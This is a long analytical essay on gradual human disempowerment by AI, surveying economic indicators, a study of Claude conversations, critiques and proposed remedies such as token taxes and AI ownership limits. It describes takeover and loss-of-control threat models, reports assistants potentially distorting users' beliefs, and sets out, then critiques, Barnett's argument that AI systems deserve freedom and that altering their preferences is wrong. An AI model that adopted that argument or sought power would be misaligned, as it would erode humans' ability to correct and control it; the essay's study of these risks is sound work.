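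Much of the risk of handing decisions to AI depends on whether people can take them back. A ship's captain who lets a pilot steer into harbor need not lose by it, because the captain can still dismiss the pilot. The arrangement becomes much more dangerous if the pilot also controls the crew, because the captain may then be unable to dismiss the pilot.

Matthew Barnett defends even a permanent loss of relative human power. He thinks disempowerment could be peaceful rather than violent. Humanity's share of wealth and decision-making would decline, but people would keep their property and legal rights and might become much richer. He argues that if an AI system has a sophisticated mind and meaningful preferences, it would be wrong to deny it freedom merely because it isn't biological. Parents let their children grow up, become independent and gain power, and he sees no reason in principle to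 treat such AI differently.

Barnett imagines genetically engineered humans whose parents design them to exist only to serve. If one of them developed a harmless wish to collect paperclips, the parents would alter the child's brain to remove it. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks much discussion of AI alignment makes the same mistake. He also makes a practical argument, similar to Assadi's about property rights, that AI systems with legal freedom would have less reason to rebel. He accepts that people understand children far better than they understand AI, and recommends extending freedoms cautiously.

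Barnett's example is a good reason not to create conscious servants, but people could also avoid that wrong by not creating conscious AI at all. His case for a future dominated by AI depends on AI having experiences or preferences that matter morally. He thinks this is likely because consciousness is widespread among animals and because planning in the real world probably requires a sophisticated mind. Nobody yet knows whether he is right. In Davidson's story, people use similar reasoning to excuse AI that produces nothing of value.

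He also defines peaceful disempowerment as an outcome in which people keep their rights and don't become poor. That makes it easier to accept, but doesn't show that the peace would last once people could no longer enforce it. Giving AI systems and people equal moral status wouldn't settle how much influence each should have. AI systems can copy themselves, so if every mind had an equal vote, whoever could make the most copies would win elections.

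## Would societies notice the loss and reverse it?

People will try to take decisions back from AI only if they see that they are losing influence, and taking them back would usually require many people, companies or countries to act together. The arguments about slow failure therefore need a further premise, that people will not see the loss in time or will fail to agree on stopping it.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". They argue mostly that societies might fail to agree on a response, because companies that gain from replacing people would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

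### What people could measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence over each of the three systems they discuss:

| System | What to track |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labor's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, separate from both labor and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; AI spending that nobody supervises; how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people |
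| Culture | How much widely consumed content people create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how ideas spread as AI becomes more common; how well AI can move people emotionally, write persuasively and create new ideologies |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; AI's role in the courts, policymaking and security forces; how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

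"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes monitoring changes that spread from one system to another, for example through AI's role in lobbying. It leaves open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points are. An indicator could therefore move a long way before anyone agreed that the change was bad.

Current statistics cover little of the table. For example, national accounts have no category for AI's share of GDP. If a translation agency replaces an employee with software, her wage becomes profit for the agency or the software company, and statisticians count it as capital income along with the rent on an office building. The best current data are on wages, jobs and AI use, and none of the datasets below covers politics.

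### Labor's share of income

Labor's share, which is workers' pay and benefits divided by the value of what US businesses outside farming produce, was at a record low of 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. These businesses account for about three quarters of GDP, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026).

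Small movements in the series mean little. In September, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg 2026) reported a share of 52.8 percent for the second quarter. The Bureau then revised its data from 2021 onward and now gives 53.0 percent as the record low, so the second-quarter figure must have been revised upward.

The long decline is also much slower than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. The share fell by about 13 points in 66 years, and at that rate it would take more than 250 years to reach zero. If AI began to replace most workers, the share would fall much faster, and the change would probably appear in the series within a year or two.

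Most of the decline came before today's AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that most of the productivity gains behind it did too. He sees no reason why the share should stop falling at 50 percent, but he also points to the 1990s, when a few companies took the early gains from computing before productivity and wages rose more widely.

Labor's share of income is a limited measure of influence. When it falls, the income goes to owners, who so far are also people, so the fall doesn't show that humanity as a whole is losing income to AI. The measure also counts a chief executive's salary as labor income. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1 percent and the purchasing power of an hour's pay rose by 1.0 percent. Workers became slightly richer while their share fell, as would happen under relative disempowerment.

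The figure is more informative about most people's influence relative to that of the rich. McGeever (2026) notes in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low* that the wealthiest Americans may account for most household spending, so total consumer spending is a poor guide to most households' influence.

### Firms that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. It draws them from a group of 1.2 million and returns to each business after twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In November 2025, the Bureau changed the question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share of firms reporting AI jumped with the new wording, so the figures before and after the change are not comparable.

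The share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In those months, between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within half a year. By early October the share had reached 24.6 percent, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's chart of the Bureau's data, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Firms' forecasts were therefore fairly accurate, though slightly low. The Federal Reserve's note reports that their forecasts for the first half of 2025 were also about right. Neither episode suggests that the spread of AI is taking companies by surprise.

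Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 percent of their firms used AI.

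None of these figures shows who makes the decisions. A bakery that asks a chatbot to word an advertisement and a lender whose software approves or rejects every loan both count as using AI, but only the lender has handed over a decision that matters to other people. Yotzov and colleagues come closer to measuring how much work AI has taken over. More than two thirds of the executives they surveyed used AI regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years, so at the beginning of 2026 the use of AI had spread much further than its effects.

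People also depend on governments for much of this information. Willison reports that the Census Bureau has come into conflict with a September 2026 presidential order on "super intelligence". A government that cared less about its citizens would also have less reason to pay for surveys that revealed this.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The 19 percent employment gap among young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed a fixed group of client firms of the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared the most exposed two fifths with the rest.

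Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15 percent. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the data grew by about 6 percent.

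Whether AI caused the gap is uncertain. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or allow for remote work and rising interest rates. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. But the gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and includes only firms that survived the whole period.

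*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' own summary of their revised study, describes the results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI did. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the patterns in an earlier version of the study were probably not early effects of AI. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

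If AI is responsible, this is an early loss of labor leverage that is hard to notice. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs. A graduate who never gets an interview can't tell whether the cause was software, interest rates or a better applicant, and she has no colleagues to strike with. Still, base pay has hardly changed, and the effect is limited to one age group in some occupations.

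### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

People can also lose influence over their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with Kulveit.

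They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade this person that the forest is worthless scrub, or pressure them into caring less about nature. Or the person might value the forest but, short of time, let the assistant write a public comment that doesn't say so.

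An automated system rated the conversations without showing the researchers the users' text. It looked for the *potential* for such effects, because it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person values or does afterward. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some of these, users asked the AI to write romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

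Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to become more common, particularly after May 2025, but the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed too. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, that culture could go wrong while people remain content with it. But people rated the conversations soon after having them, when they had had little time to regret them.

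The study has little bearing on power over institutions, because by its definition a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is not disempowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues link the study to the larger argument by suggesting that if teams of people and AI outperform people working alone, but the person in the team has stopped exercising judgment, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

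### Seeing the figures and recognizing a loss

Disagreement about why labor's share of income is falling would probably be a bigger obstacle to reversing the loss than ignorance of the decline, since journalists report every record low. The same decline could reflect weak unions, globalization or AI, and each diagnosis calls for a different response.

People may act without knowing what caused their losses. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the political effect of layoffs depends on whom the public blames, even if bad business decisions were the real cause. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Voters can also notice problems in a prosperous economy. McGeever reports that the cost of living dominated US state and city elections in 2025, although the economic data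 looked good. But voters angry about rent may elect someone who promises cheaper housing and does nothing about their declining influence.

### Does slow harm leave time to respond?

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can respond to this danger as it emerges. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup became obvious, it might be too late, and powerful opponents would resist any response. A gradual loss, by contrast, would give people years to study the problem, with more capable AI to help them. In the worst case, where everybody is losing access to basic needs or freedoms, they would have a very strong reason to act. He concludes that people should probably leave much of the work on the problem until later.

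Slowness helps only if people learn faster than they lose the ability to act on what they learn. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to weaken the usual means of correcting mistakes. Today the young workers in the Stanford data can still vote, organize and find other jobs, but nobody can be sure that AI is the cause of their problems. If employment in exposed jobs fell by 80 percent for every age group, the cause would be much clearer, but few employers would fear a strike by the remaining workers.

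Early choices can also be expensive to undo. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over how far apart the rails of a railway track should be. Britain then built thousands of miles of track to that standard. Similarly, a government that had run its tax office, courts and police on AI for ten years would have to rehire and retrain many people to stop relying on it. Even if the harm arrives slowly, people may have to prevent some of it before they can see it clearly.

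### When an agreement would hold

Davidson is optimistic about agreements partly because he thinks the leading companies and states face an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. When the same sides meet repeatedly, the fear of losing future cooperation can lead them to keep the agreement.

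Suppose two countries agree to keep people in charge of their economies and governments. While both comply, each gains 3 a year. A country that secretly breaks the agreement gains 5 a year until the other finds out, after which both abandon it and gain 1 a year. Let d be the value a leader places on a gain next year compared with the same gain now, and n the number of years before the other side discovers the cheating. Compliance pays if

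3 ≥ 5 − 4 × d^n, which means that d^n must be at least 0.5

A leader who values next year's gain at 90 percent of this year's will comply if the other side would discover cheating within six years. A leader who expects to lose office soon and values next year's gain at 70 percent will comply only if discovery takes no more than a year. If the cheater gained a permanent lead and kept the payoff of 5 forever, a leader would never do better by complying.

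With these invented numbers, slowness helps because a country that automates a little faster than it promised is unlikely to gain a permanent lead in a single year, and the other can still retaliate. But each side would need to know how many of the other's decisions AI makes, an indicator in the table that hardly anybody measures. The calculation also shows only that cooperation is possible. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, and that outcome is just as stable.

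### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička's complaints about missing opposition and one-sided feedback are part of a wider critique from August 2026. He credits Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, with bringing politics and economics into the discussion of AI risk. But he finds their scenarios close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He argues that some feedback would work against the harm, for example when people who lose their jobs vote for limits on automation.

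The criticism that the scenarios leave out opposition is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss people using the state to correct the economy, or culture to correct the state, and give reasons why this could backfire. But they say little about unions, political parties or riots.

Jedlička expects people whose income depends on AI, such as AI companies' employees and suppliers, to defend it, and people who experience it mainly as a lost job or lost autonomy to oppose it. He thinks the opponents may be stronger than in earlier waves of automation, since many of them would be skilled professionals who know how to organize. Some people become attached to AI companions and may want to protect them. Others resist when they feel that something is taking away their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. People resist only a loss that they feel, so the thumbs-up ratings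 in the Claude study suggest a limit to reactance.

He also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries differ. The European Union's labor protections and welfare systems might soften the shock. China's Communist Party could restrict AI or what people hear about it. The United States relies mostly on voluntary rules. If countries respond differently, people in one could see what had gone wrong in another and avoid it.

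Jedlička thinks the reaction could even come before the technology. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people's expectations of very advanced AI. A prediction of disempowerment could frighten people into restricting AI, and so prevent the disempowerment.

In Jedlička's historical examples, people resisted but did not always win. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the factories kept the machines. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the early 1830s had more success. According to the historians Hobsbawm and Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, those machines did not return on their former scale. In both cases, employers still needed workers for nearly all other work.

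The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, another of Jedlička's examples, shows people noticing the threat early and acting on it. After striking for almost five months, the writers won limits on studios' use of AI. They succeeded because the studios still needed them, but the union has to renegotiate its contract every few years. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, the next strike would cost the studios much less. Kulveit and colleagues predict this, and Jedlička doesn't answer the point directly.

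He concedes that some countries might still end up as the gradual scenarios describe, that governments could suppress an uprising and leave the existing order stronger for decades, and that societies that escaped past dangers may have been lucky. If he is right, a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but a violent struggle over AI could also end with most people losing their influence.

### Resistance in 2026

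People are already resisting AI. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, union campaigns and attempts to sabotage AI through "data poisoning", or planting misleading material where companies collect training data. He calls these a rehearsal of Luddism but accepts that they are too small to stop the spread of AI.

California's law against AI-only firing decisions is a more formal kind of resistance. It shows that a legislature can respond while AI's effects on employment are still small, which counts against the idea that people will notice only when it is too late. But the law protects a narrow form of influence. A manager can satisfy its wording by approving whatever the software recommends, without exercising much judgment. The Stanford data also suggest that companies adjust mainly by not hiring, and a law about firing doesn't help people who were never hired.

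The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is about how quickly companies develop the most capable AI. A slower pace would give people more time, which Davidson expects them to use. But the letter is not binding, and companies that slowed development could still replace workers with the AI they already had. A slowdown would delay the point at which institutions stopped needing people, but it would not give those institutions another reason to serve them.

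A government that counts on AI to pay its debts also has a strong reason not to slow it down. Roytburg reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chairman, Kevin Warsh, expect an AI productivity boom large enough to ease worries about a national debt of $40 trillion. Pressure from both sides fits Jedlička's picture of two opposing camps better than one of passive decline, but the camp in favor of AI currently has more power.

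These events show that some people have noticed a problem and are acting on it. They are weaker evidence that societies could reverse a serious loss, because everyone involved still had the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. A better test would be whether rules like California's survive once repealing them would save companies a lot of money.

### Would restraint leave a country behind?

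Kulveit and colleagues reply to hopes of national resistance by arguing that a country that limits AI may fall behind. If some countries give up AI's economic benefits to keep their people influential, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. The differences between countries that Jedlička describes would then not last, because the unrestrained countries would come to dominate.

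How serious this is depends on the difference in growth rates. If a restrained economy grows by 2 percent a year and its unrestrained rival by 5 percent, the restrained economy's size relative to the rival halves in about 24 years, though its own people would be about 60 percent richer by then. If the rival grows by 10 percent a year, the halving takes about nine years. The slower decline might be tolerable for a country with secure borders and reliable allies. With the faster one, the rival could soon afford a much stronger army, and skilled people and capital would have more reason to leave.

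Employers made similar predictions about earlier restraints. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that British cotton mills earned their entire net profit in the last hour of the working day, so a ten-hour limit would ruin them. Parliament imposed that limit for women and young people in 1847, and British industry kept growing. This is only partly reassuring, because shorter hours probably made tired workers more productive, while keeping people in jobs that AI does better would make production more expensive.

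Limiting AI now seems to sacrifice little output. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, who expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8 percent over three years. If they are right, even giving up the whole gain would be a small loss for a country. The estimate could prove far too low if AI improves quickly, and the pressure to abandon any limits would then grow each year. Limits on AI therefore require the smallest economic sacrifice now, when voters can see the least reason in the data to demand them.

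## Proposed remedies and their weak points

Kulveit and colleagues offer several remedies for gradual disempowerment but warn that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. A remedy has to start before most people feel any harm and last even when companies and governments would gain by dropping it. Some proposals are meant to keep people useful to institutions. Others are meant to replace people's income if they lose their jobs, or to keep them in charge of decisions whatever they earn.

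### Keeping people needed

Drago and Laine call the three parts of their program avert, diffuse and democratize. They want to avert catastrophes partly because they expect a disaster to push governments to centralize control of AI, and they doubt that anyone who gained such power would give it back. They therefore want defenses that don't require central control. Companies that make synthetic DNA would check their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Cities would test wastewater for fast-spreading pathogens, and AI would rewrite old, insecure software that controls physical infrastructure. Governments would pay for much of this through projects like Operation Warp Speed, the US program that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

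These defenses should survive competition fairly well, because a country that can stop a pandemic benefits whatever its rivals do. DNA screening is an exception, since a customer whom one supplier turns away can try a laxer one abroad. But even if the defenses succeeded completely, they would remove only one reason to concentrate control of AI, and companies would still save money by replacing workers.

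To diffuse AI, Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that replace them. Small businesses, for example, could train models on their own records and run them on their own computers. Drago and Laine also want AI to be cheap. If a system that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, an employer can afford to replace the worker, but the worker probably can't afford to buy the system and compete.

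The difficulty is that a tool can make a worker more productive while making her less valuable to employers. Suppose accounting software can do $90,000 worth of work a year alone and $150,000 worth with a bookkeeper, so an employer will pay her up to $60,000. If the next version can do $140,000 worth alone and $155,000 worth with her, she gets more done than before, but an employer will pay her at most $15,000. A company that kept paying her old salary would lose out to competitors that didn't.

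Drago and Laine admit that augmentation is not a permanent fix. They want to prolong it so that more people can acquire a stake in the AI economy and governments have time to adapt. In April 2025 they thought this period could last years, partly because of a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would take almost seven years before AI could do a person's month-long software task with 80 percent reliability. Drago and Laine thought progress would very likely speed up, but they expected AI to take longer to handle vaguer tasks that depend on context.

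The tools themselves may also shorten the period. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organization, points out that people who use AI at work generate data about how they do their jobs, including the order of their steps and the judgments they make. A supplier could use that data to build a replacement for those workers. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Drago, in his 2025 interview, recommended that people keep control of their valuable data and that society invest in open-source AI, so that model owners can't charge everyone else high rents. A self-employed bookkeeper could follow the advice about data, but an employee usually can't because her employer owns the records.

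Drago put the approach into practice by co-founding Workshop Labs, with Laine as chief technology officer. According to Drago and Laine, the company helped people teach their skills to private AI systems that they controlled. It later joined Thinking Machines, an AI company led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, where both men now work. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines still aims to build tools that work directly with people, rather than pursue full automation. This shows that investors will fund the idea, but not that such tools can compete with cheaper replacements. The Nvidia deal also shows that even a company with this aim depends heavily on a large chip supplier.

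In the longer run, Drago and Laine imagine everyone having AI agents that are aligned to them personally and earn money for them. But if anyone can run the same agent, competition will push its earnings down to roughly the cost of its computing power, as Davidson expects for AI wages in general. An owner would profit only from knowledge or taste that other people's agents lacked.

### Taxing AI use

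Taxes on AI try to replace the money that governments and workers would lose. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labor:

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base responds to taxes. If ε is 1 and capital's share rises from 40 to 90 percent, the maximum falls from 37.5 percent of GDP to about 9 percent.

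A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. AI companies commonly charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on this charge, so a 10 percent tax on $1 worth of tokens would raise 10 cents. Only companies above a certain revenue would pay, and only on sales to final consumers.

AI companies often run their models in data centers that belong to cloud providers. The provider would collect the tax and check the AI company's figures in up to three steps:

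1. It compares the number of tokens the company reports with its own independent logs.
2. If it can't verify the number, it charges a standard amount for that type of model. Norway has used a similar "norm" to stop oil companies from understating what they owe.
3. If that fails too, the company has to show outside auditors how its model generated the text.

The first two steps need methods that don't yet exist. A company can divide the same text into tokens in different ways, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or hide a model's reasoning tokens. Irwin and colleagues accept that auditors would currently have to use the third step, which companies will resist because it exposes their trade secrets.

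The tax is better designed to survive competition between countries. A user in Greece would generate revenue for Greece wherever the data center was, so an AI company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its computers. Countries without a leading AI company would benefit too. The United States could still retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, and note that the European Union passed its AI Act despite US opposition.

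A company could also avoid the tax by running an open-source model on its own chips, since nobody would bill it for tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips. If the register covered small users, it would conflict with Drago and Laine's hope that people will run powerful AI at home, beyond the control of large institutions.

The exemption for business customers is a more basic weakness. An insurer that spent $10 million on tokens to replace its claims staff would pay no tax, while a student who spent $200 would pay $20. Irwin and colleagues want the exemption so that the tax doesn't discourage investment in AI. But they also present token taxes as a way to remove companies' tax incentive to replace people, and most of that replacement would happen inside businesses, which would be exempt.

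The argument for the proposed token tax over a tax on computation is that AI companies keep finding ways to produce the same text with less computing. If the computing needed for 1,000 tokens halved, a tax on computation would raise half as much, while the token tax is expected to raise the same amount. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but the proposed tax is a percentage of the price, so if the savings halved the price, the tax would halve too.

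Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, while governments still depend on their citizens. But to address worries about innovation, they suggest that the tax take effect only once AI profits or growth become transformative. A government could do both by passing a law now with a trigger that starts the tax automatically.

### Tax proposals in 2026

In August, US Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever was more. The rates would rise automatically if unemployment went above 5 percent. The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. But the unemployment rate counts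 only people who are looking for work, so if AI led many people to give up looking, the rate could stay too low to trigger the increase.

Other members of Congress have different targets. The table draws on Osmonbekov and on Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*.

| Sponsor | What the proposal would tax | Who or what would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | Electricity used by data centers above 1 megawatt, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, raising an estimated $1.76 billion a year | Possible uses include affordable housing, public lands and infrastructure |
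| Ron Wyden | AI data centers, through a new excise tax and changes to their tax treatment | Partly workers displaced by AI |
| Elizabeth Warren | AI companies, partly according to their data centers' energy use | Workers |
| Bernie Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a one-time 50 percent tax | The public, through shares in the companies |

In mid-October 2026 these taxes on AI and robots were still proposals, and the White House favored deregulation, according to Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Defining what to tax is a problem in other countries too. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what counts as one robot.

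Some governments are still competing to tax AI less. Ohio exempted data center equipment from sales tax to attract investment and expected to lose $136 million in 2026. It lost $1.6 billion, according to TechRadar's *'They seem to have more money than God'*. The governor then paused new applications, which shows that a state can withdraw from this competition once the cost is clear. The AI industry can also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the industry, began 2026 with $70 million, according to Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'*.

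### Basic income and shared ownership

A basic income would pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they worked, so companies would still have customers. Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, proposes funding one partly with a tax on AI. His *Tax the Bots* cites a suggestion by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that token taxes take 3 percent of AI companies' revenue. That would fund only a small income. Giving about 260 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.1 trillion a year. A 3 percent tax would raise that much only if AI companies had $104 trillion in revenue, more than three times the size of the US economy. A 50 percent tax would require about $6 trillion in revenue, but it would give companies a much stronger reason to leave the country or avoid the tax.

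A basic income also leaves people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of shift, in which the burden moves from the economy to the state. Drago and Laine suggest constitutional rules that require governments to meet basic needs, or a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and must pay citizens a set percentage directly.

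Alaska has tried something similar, paying residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and in 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the payment by about half. Alaskans could still vote, and most working-age residents had jobs, but neither prevented the cut. An AI fund would need legal protection for its payments as well as its capital, and courts willing to enforce that protection.

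Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would go further by taking the tax in shares. *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, published in LPE Project by the legal scholars who proposed the idea, says this would give the public "a voice inside the nation's largest AI firms" as well as revenue. Voting shares would address the gap between receiving income from companies and controlling them. But whoever ran the fund would cast the votes, and a government with a half stake in the leading AI companies would lose money whenever it restrained them, like an oil state that owns its oil company. The fund could also lose its value if new companies overtook the ones it held shares in.

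The idea has support beyond Sanders. OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" and Anthropic has called for national funds, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. But Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that many participants in a consultation by an industry and civil society group worried that the solutions under discussion might be too small if AI advanced quickly.

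### Limits on what AI may decide and own

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, keep AI from acting alone in some fields, and restrict its ownership of assets. They would also tax AI revenue progressively and use some of the money to subsidize human work in important sectors. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning anything, serving as senior executives, or sitting on boards. They want the ban passed now, while it still sounds silly and companies have little to lose from it.

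Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. As with California's law on firing, a company could technically comply with Drago and Laine's ban by appointing a human director who signs whatever the software recommends. Inspectors could check how often the director overruled the software, but rare overruling might only mean that the software's recommendations were good.

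Limits on AI owning property can also conflict with other remedies. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law treat AI programs as legal persons, as it treats companies, so that taxes can help control them. Each program would have its own corporate shell. A legal person can normally own property, so lawmakers who wanted both reforms would have to write an exception for AI or ensure that a human ultimately owned every shell.

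### AI delegates and stronger democracy

AI delegates would represent individuals in politics and negotiations. Kulveit and colleagues hope these delegates could advocate faithfully for people while working fast enough to keep up with automated institutions. If 400 families rent from the same landlord, agreeing on a list of repairs and negotiating it might take them months of meetings, but their delegates could do it in an afternoon. Politicians could also consult delegates to learn what voters want in more detail than a poll provides. Drago and Laine mention the AI Objectives Institute's Talk to the City, an early tool for gathering public opinion on a large scale.

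Delegates hold up better under competition than most remedies because they make people faster instead of making AI slower. But competition would also push the families to give up oversight. Those who insisted on approving each decision would slow the negotiation and get worse terms than those who let their delegates act freely. Over time, most might stop paying attention. The families would also depend on the company that supplied the delegates, though owning the model would reduce this dependence if they could afford the hardware. Wealthier people could afford better delegates or more of them.

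An AI delegate can state its owner's demands but can't give the owner anything to withhold if they are refused. If a data center developer offered a landlord far more for the land than his tenant pays, a better-argued letter from the tenant's delegate would be unlikely to change his mind.

The last part of Drago and Laine's program, democratizing institutions, is meant to help people enforce such demands. They want campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures, so that a government using AI can't act before anyone can check it. AI could also track which companies lobbied for a law. These reforms require no global agreement, and most would be worthwhile even if labor-replacing AI never arrived. But politicians who benefit from the present rules would have to approve them.

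Drago and Laine are less convincing when they propose AI as a trusted adviser with no agenda of its own. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they expect developers by default to align AI with a corporate statement or a political compromise, so citizens who relied on such an adviser would be trusting whoever had written that statement or compromise.

### Aligning whole systems

Kulveit and colleagues see limits on AI as a way to buy time for a more ambitious project, "ecosystem alignment". Researchers would study how people, AI systems and institutions together produce outcomes, and how to keep those outcomes in line with human values. They would draw on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. A program that advised one fishing captain well, for example, would solve only part of the problem, because the outcome also depends on the other boats, the market and the rules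 on catches.

The remedy Kulveit and colleagues suggest in "Gradual Disempowerment" is still a proposal for research. They say that nobody has a compelling vision of how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept meaningful influence, and they find it unclear what it would mean for a large system to serve individuals. They also warn that giving people more direct power might not help, since a direct democracy might serve its citizens worse in the long run if harmful cultural changes could affect the state more easily.

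Research on aligning a whole society with its citizens' wishes would create a danger if it succeeded, because a government with that knowledge would probably also know how to align society with its own wishes. The knowledge would be safe only if citizens could still control how officials used it, which is the influence the research is supposed to preserve.
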